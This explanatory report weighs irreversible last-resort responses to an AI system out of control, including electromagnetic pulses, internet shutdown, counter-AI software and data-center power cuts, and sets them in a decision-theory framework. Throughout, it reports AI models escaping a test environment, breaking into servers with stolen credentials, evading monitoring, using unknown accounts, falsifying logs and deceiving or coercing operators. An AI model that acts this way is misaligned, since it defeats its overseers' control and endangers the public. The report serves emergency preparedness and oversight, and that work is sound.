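# Deciding on irreversible last-resort measures under deep uncertainty

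## What makes an untested last resort hard to decide on

A last-resort measure is a seriously harmful action that people consider only when milder ones have failed or would come too late. Suppose a government's advisers report that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may have escaped human control. The government has to decide whether to use the only measure they know of that might stop it, such as cutting off much of the internet. The measure would do great harm, has never been tried, and could not be undone. Most of the evidence on how such decisions turn out comes from engineering and medicine, where people have faced similar choices on a smaller scale.

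In the AI case, the threat is usually called loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside human control and its operators cannot readily stop it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. A minor loss of control has already happened. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for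 the test.

In a larger incident, the advisers would probably disagree. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a cyberattack across the world, and the players had to recommend a response. They favored very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. Many thought that if a rogue AI agent was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agent had already spread through so many systems. The exercise is decent evidence of how officials reason, but not of how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote the attack into the scenario.

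The remedies are as problematic as the diagnosis. The RAND researcher Michael Vermeer looked at measures that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach, and found significant limitations and risks in every one.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Much of the later work on decisions of this kind goes back to a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under what he called risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. An insurer can use those records to estimate roughly how many houses will burn down next year, though not which ones, and set its premiums to match. Under what he called uncertainty, people do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique"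 and they cannot put together a group of similar cases. The escape of an AI system is a situation of this kind, since nobody has records of a large number of similar escapes.

Knight himself wrote that his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable odds makes no difference to conduct when only one case is at issue. A person turns an opinion into odds such as "three chances in ten" and feels the same about them as about any other odds. This does little damage in ordinary life, because people make many judgments and their errors partly cancel out, so a sensible person seldom treats one case as completely isolated. Knight allowed one exception, a decision that puts someone's whole fortune or life at stake.

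A last resort against a catastrophe falls under that exception. It is a one-shot decision, a choice that cannot be repeated, so good and bad luck do not average out. Unlike an insurer, which makes up the loss from misjudging one house on the others it covers, a government that misjudges an escaped AI system may have no later chance to recover.

Knight's two categories turned out to be too coarse for many practical problems, and researchers have since divided up the territory beyond risk. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry of 2013, place five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance:

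- At level 1 the future is clear enough that people do not bother to measure their doubt.
- At level 2 they can describe it in statistical terms, which is roughly Knight's risk.
- At level 3 they can list several possible futures and rank them as more or less likely, without putting numbers on them.
- At level 4 they can still list the possibilities but can no longer rank them, either because they lack the knowledge or because the people deciding cannot agree on a ranking.
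- At level 5 "what is known is only that we do not know".

Deep uncertainty covers levels 4 and 5. It means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how things work, or the value of outcomes. All three would be in doubt after an AI escape. The advisers might not know how likely it is that the system is loose. They might not agree on how it spreads, so they could not work out whether cutting a network would stop it. They might also disagree about how many deaths from a shutdown are acceptable to avoid a larger disaster that may never come. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, adds the available actions to the list, since decision-makers may not know all their options.

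The words "or cannot agree on" matter in practice because a government can be deeply uncertain even when the agencies advising it are not. One agency may be confident that the threat is real, while another is equally confident that it is a false alarm.

The true explanation may also be one that nobody has thought of. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness, and Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) suggest in *Tough enough?* that it is typical of the deepest levels of uncertainty. The players in the RAND exercise were mostly at level 4, meaning they had a list of suspects and could not settle on one. A real AI system might do something that nobody has considered.

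Collecting more information does not reliably resolve these difficulties. Walker and his co-authors point out that new knowledge can increase uncertainty, because it may show that a process is more complicated than people thought. For example, an investigator who finds one unexpected copy of an AI system now has to wonder how many more there are.

Some things can still be known under deep uncertainty. Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is a well-studied example. *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2013) compares twenty published probability distributions for it, which differ a lot. Averaging them would not settle the matter, because the underlying models draw on related data and so are not independent. The data needed to decide between the models are unavailable because there is only one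 Earth to observe. Yet all twenty distributions make a value below 1°C very unlikely, and most put much of their weight between 2 and 4.5°C. They differ most on very high values, which would also do the most damage. Evidence of this quality supports a range and rules some values out, but a decision-maker who insists on a single number will get someone's opinion.

### Four features that make each other worse

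An action is irreversible if it is impossible or impractical to undo within the time that matters. For a patient whose ventilator needs electricity tonight, wrecking the power grid is irreversible, even though engineers can rebuild it in a few years.

In the AI case, the act is irreversible, inaction may be irreversible too, there is only one try, and nobody can fully test the measure beforehand. People often face each of these difficulties separately and have sensible ways of coping. The combination is much worse because each way of coping depends on one of the other difficulties being absent.

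When no threat is growing, a decision about an irreversible act can be delayed. A town that is unsure whether to cut down an old forest can leave it standing for another year and find out more, because the forest will still be there. Waiting works much less well when a threat grows in the meantime. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A government's decision to wait for better evidence could therefore be irreversible too.

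When only inaction is irreversible, it makes sense to act early and apologize afterwards if the alarm was false. Authorities evacuate a coast ahead of a hurricane on fairly weak evidence, and if the storm turns away, people go home after a limited disruption. A government cannot treat an irreversible last-resort measure this way, because the harm remains even if the alarm turns out to be false.

An untested last resort has no track record, which makes having only one try harder to accept. A patient may have a particular heart operation only once, but can rely on the results of thousands of other people who have had it. Knight argued more generally that a case's uniqueness does not matter if someone can calculate a real probability for it.

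When a full test is impossible, people usually start small, watch what happens and correct their mistakes on the next attempt. This works only if there is a next attempt and the small version resembles the large one. Climate researchers have argued in some detail over the second condition.

Their dispute is about solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for instance with fine particles high in the atmosphere. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* quotes the philosopher Martin Bunzl, who contrasts geoengineering with a vaccine. Doctors can try a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk, but nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere", so on this view researchers have to go straight from a computer model to the whole planet.

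MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, thought the claim that only full-scale use could test geoengineering was too strong, and they examined what researchers could learn from a smaller trial. They ran a climate model in which the sun's strength rose and fell in regular cycles, from 2 to 64 years long, and measured how clearly the effect stood out from natural climate variation. A ten-year trial, at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, could let researchers say with 90% confidence that the climate's response over some decades was no more than 1.5°C above their estimate. Getting an accurate figure could take several decades. Some effects, such as changes in ocean circulation, appear too slowly for any short trial to measure.

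The simulations also showed that a small test can mislead. Relative to the change in global temperature, rainfall over India reacted up to about seven times as strongly to a two-year cycle as to a lasting change. A short trial taken at face value would therefore greatly overstate how much permanent use would disrupt the Indian rains. These results come from a single climate model, so the exact factor deserves little trust. Still, it seems true in any field that a partial test reduces the uncertainty about a remedy but leaves people to extrapolate the rest.

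<!-- Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The general point holds in other fields too: a partial test shrinks the uncertainty about a remedy, and someone still has to extrapolate the rest of the way." -->

A government could similarly rehearse parts of an AI emergency measure, by disconnecting one region for an hour or running drills with the people who would carry it out, but it could not try the measure against the system it is meant to stop. AI also poses a difficulty that the atmosphere does not, because models may operate differently in tests than in real use, as Somani and colleagues note.

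Even using the measure may not show whether it works. If the government goes ahead and no catastrophe follows, observers may be unable to tell whether the measure worked or the threat was never real.

### A running example

A small numerical example lets readers compare decision methods on the same problem. The numbers are invented to show how the methods work, not to estimate any actual danger. Losses are in arbitrary units, so only their relative sizes matter.

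The threat is real with probability *p*, and a real threat that nobody stops causes a loss of 1,000. The decision-maker has three options. Waiting causes no loss in itself. The partial measure, a milder, reversible step, causes a loss of 20 and stops a real threat with probability 0.2. The full measure, the irreversible last resort, causes a loss of 200 and stops a real threat with probability *e*, its efficacy. Both measures cause these losses whether or not they work.

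| Option | Threat not real | Threat real, measure works | Threat real, measure fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | does not apply | 1,000 |
| Partial measure | 20 | 20 | 1,020 |
| Full measure | 200 | 200 | 1,200 |

The largest loss in the table, 1,200, occurs when the full measure fails against a real threat, because society then suffers both the disaster and the harm done by the measure.

The advisers first estimate that *p* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5. This gives a 70% chance that the full measure would do its harm when there was no real threat, a 15% chance that it would stop a real threat, and a 15% chance that it would fail against one. After a second report, they raise *p* to 0.8 and leave *e* unchanged. The chance of doing harm when there was no real threat falls to 20%, and the other two chances rise to 40% each. Stronger evidence of the threat has therefore raised the chances of a rescue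 and of the worst outcome, failure against a real threat, by 25 percentage points each.

These estimates are deeply uncertain. Informed people could defend any value of *p* from 0.05 to 0.9 and any value of *e* from 0.1 to 0.9. The chance that the full measure prevents a disaster is *p* times *e*, because the threat has to be real and the measure has to work. That chance is 0.005, or one in 200, at the low ends of both ranges and 0.81, or about four in five, at the high ends. Two advisers with the same evidence could therefore give defensible estimates of it that differ by a factor of 162.

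The example holds the losses fixed, but in a real emergency people would also argue about the 200 and the 1,000, and the side effects of an untried measure may be among the least known quantities. It also treats the threat as either real or not. Helgeson discusses the trade-off in this kind of simplification: experts can assign more credible probabilities to a few broad possibilities than to many narrow ones, but each broad possibility then combines outcomes that differ in how bad they are, as the 1,000 does here.

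Drawing up such a table is a separate task that comes before choosing a row in it. A decision-maker therefore starts by listing the options, then judges the threat and the remedy with help from past cases. The next step is to apply the decision methods and find a way to proceed when they give different answers. A government also has to decide who may act, and prepare the means, before any warning comes.

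## Listing the options for stopping an AI system out of control

A government can justify a last resort only by showing that it is better than the best alternative, so it first needs a list of the alternatives. Suppose an adviser in the running example found a fourth option that stopped a real threat as often as the full measure but caused a loss of 50 instead of 200. The full measure would then be worse than the fourth option at every value of *p* and *e*, so the government could reject it without estimating either number. A government that didn't know about the fourth option might choose the full measure and cause 150 units of needless harm.

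Public debate often considers only one option, a "kill switch". One switch can stop every machine in a factory, but for AI that is still more of an aspiration than a reality, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told Hall that a cutoff at a single site is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, while a worldwide one would be almost impossible. He thinks local steps could be enough for the kind of incident that has happened so far. The escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 fits that view, since its immediate consequences were limited, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The options are much worse when the system has spread or nobody knows where it is running.

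### Three measures with global reach

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumed the worst case, in which an AI system had spread around the world or was about to, and officials had already judged it a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger. In the terms of the running example, he took *p* to be high and asked about *e* and the harm each measure would do.

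Vermeer considered only fast, worldwide measures that the United States could take alone. This excluded many of the milder options, such as cutting power to particular data centers or dividing up networks, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks a full strategy would probably need such steps. He also dropped physical strikes on power plants and computing sites because they would be hard to extend worldwide. That left an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialized software to fight the rogue AI.

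A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon that explodes in space. It produces high voltages in wires on the ground and can damage electronics over a wide area. The aim would be to wreck the computers, communications and power supply that the AI needs. A pulse that destroyed enough hardware would remove the AI altogether, while a weaker one would only limit what it could do. Vermeer argues that the measure makes sense only under four assumptions:

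1. The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that matter.
2. The government would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The pulse would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and respond.
4. Other nuclear powers would not answer with a massive nuclear attack.

The damage is very hard to predict because it depends heavily on the design of each device, ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Laboratory experiments have shown that shielding and surge protectors can limit the damage, but not what would happen to a whole country's equipment. Vermeer concludes that the real effect is probably unknowable unless someone sets off a pulse. He adds that large computing facilities, the likeliest targets, may be especially well shielded, while the pulse might well disrupt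 the power grid. The government could therefore black out its own cities and leave many of the AI's computers intact, although the loss of electricity might still hamper the AI.

A small trial would be less useful here than in solar geoengineering, where MacMynowski and colleagues found that a limited experiment could narrow the uncertainty. Even one test pulse over inhabited land would cause some of the same harm as full deployment, and other countries might mistake it for an attack.

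Each pulse is strong only over a fairly small area, so a wide attack would need many weapons. As a rough illustration, Vermeer says that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear detonations. Hitting a short list of known sites would take far fewer, but he points out that the authorities could cut the power to those sites instead. They would therefore be most tempted to use a pulse when nobody knows where the AI is, but they would then need the most weapons.

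Even a pulse that worked as planned could be a mistake. People would need computers, communications and electricity to deal with any part of the AI that survived, and the pulse would have crippled all of these. Other governments would also be unable to tell the pulse from the start of a nuclear war, unless the United States had convincingly explained its intentions beforehand.

Doubts about the damage and the number of weapons lower the pulse's efficacy, *e*. Doubts about self-inflicted harm and retaliation affect its cost, which the running example holds fixed at 200. A pulse that set off a nuclear war could do as much harm as the disaster the government was trying to prevent. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the pulse had to cover the world.

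Shutting down the internet has a more modest aim, which is to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to stop existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer looked at three parts of the internet that a government might try to disable:

- The routing system, through which networks tell each other where to send traffic. The government would need control of nearly all the largest network operators at the same time, and most of them are probably outside the United States. The AI would also have to be unable to set up useful routes of its own, which Vermeer doubts in the case of a very capable system.
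- The directory that translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. This is easier to reach, because most of the organizations that run its top level are American and the rest are in allied countries. Stored copies of the directory would keep much of the internet working for about a day. A bigger doubt is whether the AI would need the directory at all, since it exists mainly for the convenience of people.
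- The physical connections. Disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, with nearly unanimous international agreement. Even then, traffic would probably slow down without stopping.

An internet shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety services, traffic control, industrial systems and the armed forces. The harm would depend on how long the shutdown lasted and how well society had prepared. The shutdown might also hamper the people responding to the AI more than the AI itself, because they rely on the internet working normally and a capable AI might not.

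Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI, which would remain on every machine it had already reached. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate them. At best, a shutdown could give people time to try some other remedy.

Software that fights the rogue AI could take two forms. One, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, hindering it without removing it. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to break into the machines where the rogue AI was running and adapt quickly enough to compete with it. The hunter/killer AI would also have to remain under human control.

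Vermeer suspects that these last two requirements conflict. Restrictions that keep the hunter under control may leave it too weak to defeat an unrestricted opponent. But the hunter could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines, and this advantage might outweigh the restrictions. A similar trade-off applies to the digital vermin. An off switch would let people stop the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

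Such software would do much less damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown if it worked, but if it escaped control, the government would have two rogue systems to deal with. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other measures, but highly speculative. Since he wrote, the July 2026 escape has made it more plausible that such software could break into other machines, and less plausible that its developers could control it. But OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, so the escape is weak evidence about a tool built for tight control.

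Vermeer suggests treating the three measures as layers of one defense, with the counter-AI software first, an internet shutdown second and the pulse as the last resort. However, using one option may remove another. Software that travels over the internet cannot reach new machines once the internet is down, and a pulse might destroy the data centers that the counter-AI software runs on. A government would therefore have to think about the order beforehand.

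Overall, he finds that none of the three is likely to be reliable. This finding applies to measures that one country could use in a hurry, and he expects that planning with other countries before a crisis would make more options available. The finding is therefore a reason to look harder at local and coordinated measures, which his selection rule left out.

### Cutting the power to a data center

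Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied the best-known local measure. Their paper, from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, asks whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting the electricity to the building where it runs. They put this step at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise, and for each one they give reasons why it might fail:

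1. The developer, or the company using the system, detects and monitors what it is doing. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and cancels its access to accounts. This fails if the system has access that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are already running on machines that the developer does not control.
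4. The data center's operator shuts down the whole facility. This fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order a shutdown, but that takes time.
5. The authorities force network companies to disconnect the facility. This may fail if they miss even one connection, and the legal powers for it are unsuitable, untested or both.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts off grid electricity. This fails if backup power keeps the facility running or the AI can use computers outside US jurisdiction.

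The ladder is useful even to a government that never cuts power, because it lists less disruptive, reversible steps before drastic ones. Some of those milder steps may already be unreliable. Colgan and colleagues report signs that AI agents in tests can get around monitoring, and say that agents have obtained and used accounts unknown to their operators.

Colgan and colleagues explain why a government should not assume that the six steps would fail independently of one another. A capable AI might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or give its operators false information so that they see nothing wrong. One successful deception could then defeat several steps at once. If each of the first five steps failed half the time, independently of the others, all five would fail together in only one case out of 32, but such a deception could bring that chance much closer to one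 in two.

Colgan and colleagues base their case for a power cut on a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and the developer cannot switch it off. They do not base it on a threat to civilization, because officials in such an emergency might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In their illustration, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented computers in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins to extract payments from them. It gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The developer has no control over the adapted version, and nobody has a complete list of the accounts it can use. Cutting the power to that one data center would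 do far less harm than an internet shutdown, and the power company could restore it later.

This may work in only a narrow range of cases, because the system has to be dangerous enough to justify the cut but unable to move elsewhere before it happens. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other computers, and they acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. Finding the right building could also be difficult. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

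Even with the right building, cutting the grid supply may not switch off the computers. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. US officials can now use this ability to move data centers off the grid in a heat wave. In May 2026 the Energy Department authorized PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, to direct data centers and other big customers to run their backup generators as a last resort, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026). By July the department had issued six such authorizations for PJM and approved a similar step for a second operator, whose territory runs from Montana to Louisiana (Spotlight PA, 2026).

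A data center operator who is willing to help can turn the computers off, so the authorities would need to cut the grid supply when the operator is unwilling or compromised. But that operator would still control the backup generators, so the authorities would also need some way to stop the backup supply, or would have to wait for it to run out.

The law causes further delay. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, and that the people who wrote them did not imagine that a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. If private companies refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts,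 but the AI might have copied itself elsewhere by the time a court order took effect.

Lawmakers could shorten this delay, and members of Congress have proposed shutdown laws, but someone would still have to locate the AI and turn off the generators. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut a weak backstop at best. Their legal finding covers only the United States, so the delay could be longer or shorter elsewhere.

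### Matching the response to the incident

With so many options, a government needs some way to decide which of them fit a given incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a scheme with three classes of severity:

- In Class 0, the response affects a single data center at most. Examples are closer monitoring, isolating one system and switching it off.
- In Class 1, the incident is serious enough to justify real restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down groups of data centers or disconnecting parts of a network.
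- In Class 2, it justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity. The government would accept catastrophic harm in order to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries are unclear, but he expects a large jump in harm between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that can't be contained by shutting down one data center would probably involve many copies or many cooperating systems, so shutting down two or three is unlikely to be enough. If he is right, a government may find plenty of mild options and plenty of drastic ones, but few in between. The running example has a similar gap, with one measure that costs 20 and another that costs 200.

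The scheme also separates accidental loss of control from adversarial AI. In an accident, AI systems might react to each other too quickly for people to intervene, much as automated trading can cause a sudden market crash. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading after steep falls, and nuclear reactors shut down rapidly when safety readings pass set limits. An adversarial AI works against attempts to stop it, so he recommends deliberate escalation, in which officials authorize each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

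The right type of response depends on what caused the incident. A circuit breaker that resets after an hour would let an adversarial AI resume its work, while a shutdown lasting weeks would be needless after a brief malfunction. Yet the cause may be the hardest thing to establish, as the officials' disagreements in the exercise by Smith and colleagues suggest. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his scheme and names this as a limitation. The scheme can therefore help people prepare responses for each type of incident, but not work out which type they are facing.

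His distinction between containing a threat and neutralizing it also affects which measures count as reversible. Containment stops the AI from acting freely, and neutralization removes it. An AI that survives containment, perhaps as dormant copies, may start up again when people restore the network or the power, and it might have learned from its first failure. The government could therefore face the same threat again if it lifts containment too early.

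Engineers can reverse an internet shutdown by reconnecting the cables, but against an adversarial AI they might not dare to do so for months, and the harm would grow all that time. A measure that seems temporary can thus become irreversible within the time that matters. Gruetzemacher writes that keeping some restrictions in place indefinitely or replacing the affected equipment would almost certainly neutralize the threat, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to existential. Counter-AI software could be valuable after a shutdown, and he would sooner use it then than for the initial containment, because it cannot immediately cut off the computers, networks and electricity that the AI depends on.

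He also suggests a rule for moving from one class of response to the next. The damage that triggers a response should be roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. This rules out the clearest overreactions, such as blacking out a country to stop a minor fraud.

Passing this test is not enough to justify a measure, as the running example shows. The full measure passes easily, because its loss of 200 is far below the 1,000 at stake. It passes just as easily at the lowest defensible values of *p* and *e*, where it has only a one in 200 chance of preventing a disaster. Gruetzemacher partly addresses this problem by requiring extremely confident verification of the threat before any Class 2 response, though he concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. His rule does not address efficacy, so a government could verify a threat beyond doubt and still choose a measure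 unlikely to stop it.

### The options side by side

The table below lists the measures roughly from mildest to most drastic. Vermeer, Colgan and colleagues, and Gruetzemacher do not rate them on a common scale, so many entries on reversibility and testing are inferences from their descriptions. The running example's partial measure resembles the local steps in the upper rows, and its full measure resembles the drastic ones near the bottom.

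People can rehearse nearly all of the local steps on working equipment. For the wider measures they can test only parts, or small versions.

| Measure | Reach | Can people undo it? | Harm done | What they can test beforehand | What they cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system more closely and isolate it | One system | Yes | Very small | Detection tools and isolation drills | Whether the escaped system would hide its activity |
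| Disconnect the system and cancel its access | One company's systems | Yes | Small loss of service | The whole procedure | Whether the system has access that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | All copies that the developer controls | Yes | Customers lose the service | A complete shutdown | Whether copies are running elsewhere |
| Shut down a data center | One facility | Yes | All its customers lose service | A complete shutdown of one site | Whether the operator would cooperate in a crisis |
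| Force network companies to disconnect a facility | One facility | Yes | All its customers lose their connection | Cutting the known connections | Whether a connection remains that nobody knows about |
| Cut grid power to a facility | One facility, perhaps its neighbors | Yes | A local power cut | The cut itself, and how long backup power lasts | Whether the AI would move before the power failed |
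| Restrict networks and computing across a region or country | Regional or national | Yes, but not safely while the AI survives | Severe economic harm and shortages | Short, local outages | The effects of a long outage |
| Release counter-AI software | Possibly global | Only if people keep control of it | Small if it works, large if it escapes control | Its performance on isolated networks | Its performance against the real opponent |
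| Shut down the global internet | Most of the world, with gaps | The connections, yes; much of the harm, no | Failures in payments, public safety and industry | Parts of it, on small networks | Whether it would stop the AI's communications |
| Shut down power and production on a wide scale | National or wider | Slowly; the deaths, no | Catastrophic loss of food, water and medical care | Restart drills and short, local outages | How well society would cope with a long shutdown |
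| Set off electromagnetic pulses | Very large areas; global only with very many weapons | No | Wrecked electronics and power grids, and a risk of nuclear war | Single devices in a laboratory | The total damage, and how other nuclear powers would react |

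## Judging whether the threat is real and the remedy will work

To compare its options, a government needs to estimate *p*, the probability that the threat is real, and *e*, the probability that the full measure would stop a real threat. Nobody will know either precisely, but advisers can narrow the ranges and avoid some well-understood mistakes, such as counting the same evidence twice or relying on a test without an opponent.

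### How much an alarm proves

An accurate monitor can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm if the threat it looks for is rare. Suppose one in every 10,000 cases is a real escape, and a monitor catches 90% of escapes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. In a million cases, it would catch 90 of the 100 escapes and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be real.

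The one in 10,000 is the base rate, which is how common real escapes are before anyone considers the alarm. It matters as much as the quality of the detector. If the base rate were one in 1,000, the same alarm would have about an 8% chance of being real, and at one in 100 the chance would be about 48%. Nobody knows the base rate for AI escapes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that loss of control lacks relevant historical data. The escape of July 2026 proves that the rate is above zero, but it is a poor guide to how often an escape would be dangerous enough to call for a last resort.

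Real detectors have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested software for detecting when an outsider has tricked an AI agent into working for them. One detector looked good on a standard measure, rating an attacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one 88% of the time. Yet when 2% of sessions contained an attack, it gave about 12 false alerts for every true one. Most developers would not have noticed, because attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in the eleven earlier evaluations the paper examined. The exact figures do not carry over from hijacked agents to escaped ones, but false alerts can outnumber true ones whenever the threat is rare.

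The US missile warning system shows how often people watching for a rare catastrophe may have to judge whether an alarm is real. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about its signals and another 147 about possible threats to North America, according to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Four times they moved up a level and brought in more senior people, because of a rocket body falling out of orbit, simulated data that had accidentally got into the live computer, a Soviet training launch, and a faulty chip. They never reached the highest level, which would have included the president.

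These figures are a good guide to how often the system raised false alarms, but they can't show how reliably it would have caught a real attack, because none came. Detection reliability is hard to establish for AI monitors too. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehavior in real use.

An alarm that is usually false is still useful. In the example, a real escape is about 90 times as likely after the alarm sounds as before. That is a good reason to wake people up and have them check, but it is nowhere near enough to justify an irreversible act.

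### When a second report adds nothing

To get from 0.9% to the running example's first estimate of *p* = 0.3, the advisers would need further evidence that was about 48 times more likely if the threat was real than if it was not. This number is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds, which advisers multiply by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 0.3 is the same as odds of 3 to 7, so a second report that is about 9.3 times more likely if the threat is real than if it is not would raise the odds to 28 to 7, or 4 to 1. That is a probability of 0.8, the running example's second estimate.

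The calculation is valid only if the second report adds information to the first. If both agencies relied on the same source, the second report would have followed the first whether or not the threat was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and *p* stays at 0.3.

Even suspected overlap between sources greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose an independent agency would send such a report 84% of the time if the threat were real and 9% of the time if it were not, which gives the likelihood ratio of 9.3. If there is an even chance that the agency is only repeating the first, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and *p* rises to only 0.42.

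Several warnings can come from a single fault, so counting them can overstate the evidence for a threat. Early on June 3, 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command indicated that submarines had launched two missiles toward the United States, and 18 seconds later it indicated more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared but soon showed land-based missiles too, and the Pentagon's command post also received a warning. All of these warnings came from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that analyzed the sensor data, where a faulty chip was randomly replacing zeros with 2s. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to the president, traced three false warnings in two weeks to that chip.

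The officers realized within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and command posts were seeing different things. The first check was possible because the system had two kinds of sensor. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor and radars tracked the missile itself, so the same error was unlikely to affect both. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, sensors in space that showed no attack resolved three of four such incidents. In the fourth, satellites caused the alarm by registering reflected sunlight as rocket flames.

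A shared source is harder to spot in intelligence work, where it may be a person few analysts have met. According to the National Security Archive, a key part of the US case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on one informant, Curveball, whose credibility was already in serious doubt. His claims still went into the case for war without a caveat, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

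After an AI escape, the agencies assessing the threat might well all rely on the developer's logs. They could analyze the logs separately and reach the same conclusion, but if an AI system had altered the logs, they would all be misled. The advisers would therefore need some evidence that the AI could not have falsified, such as readings from an electricity meter that is not connected to any network.

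### Not knowing whom to blame

Advisers may be sure that an attack is happening and still not know what is behind it. In July 2026, it took several days to identify the source of an attack on Hugging Face. The company announced on July 16 that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and Booth reports that it went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken in.

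Robot Insurgency, the exercise RAND published in October 2025, explored how this kind of doubt would affect a government. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Each two-hour session had two turns. In the first, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they received confirmation that AI agents were acting on their own, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

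In the first turn, the players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond assertively and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China, and thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks against a rogue AI. A government can hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players toward more aggressive action, even when it was itself disruptive.

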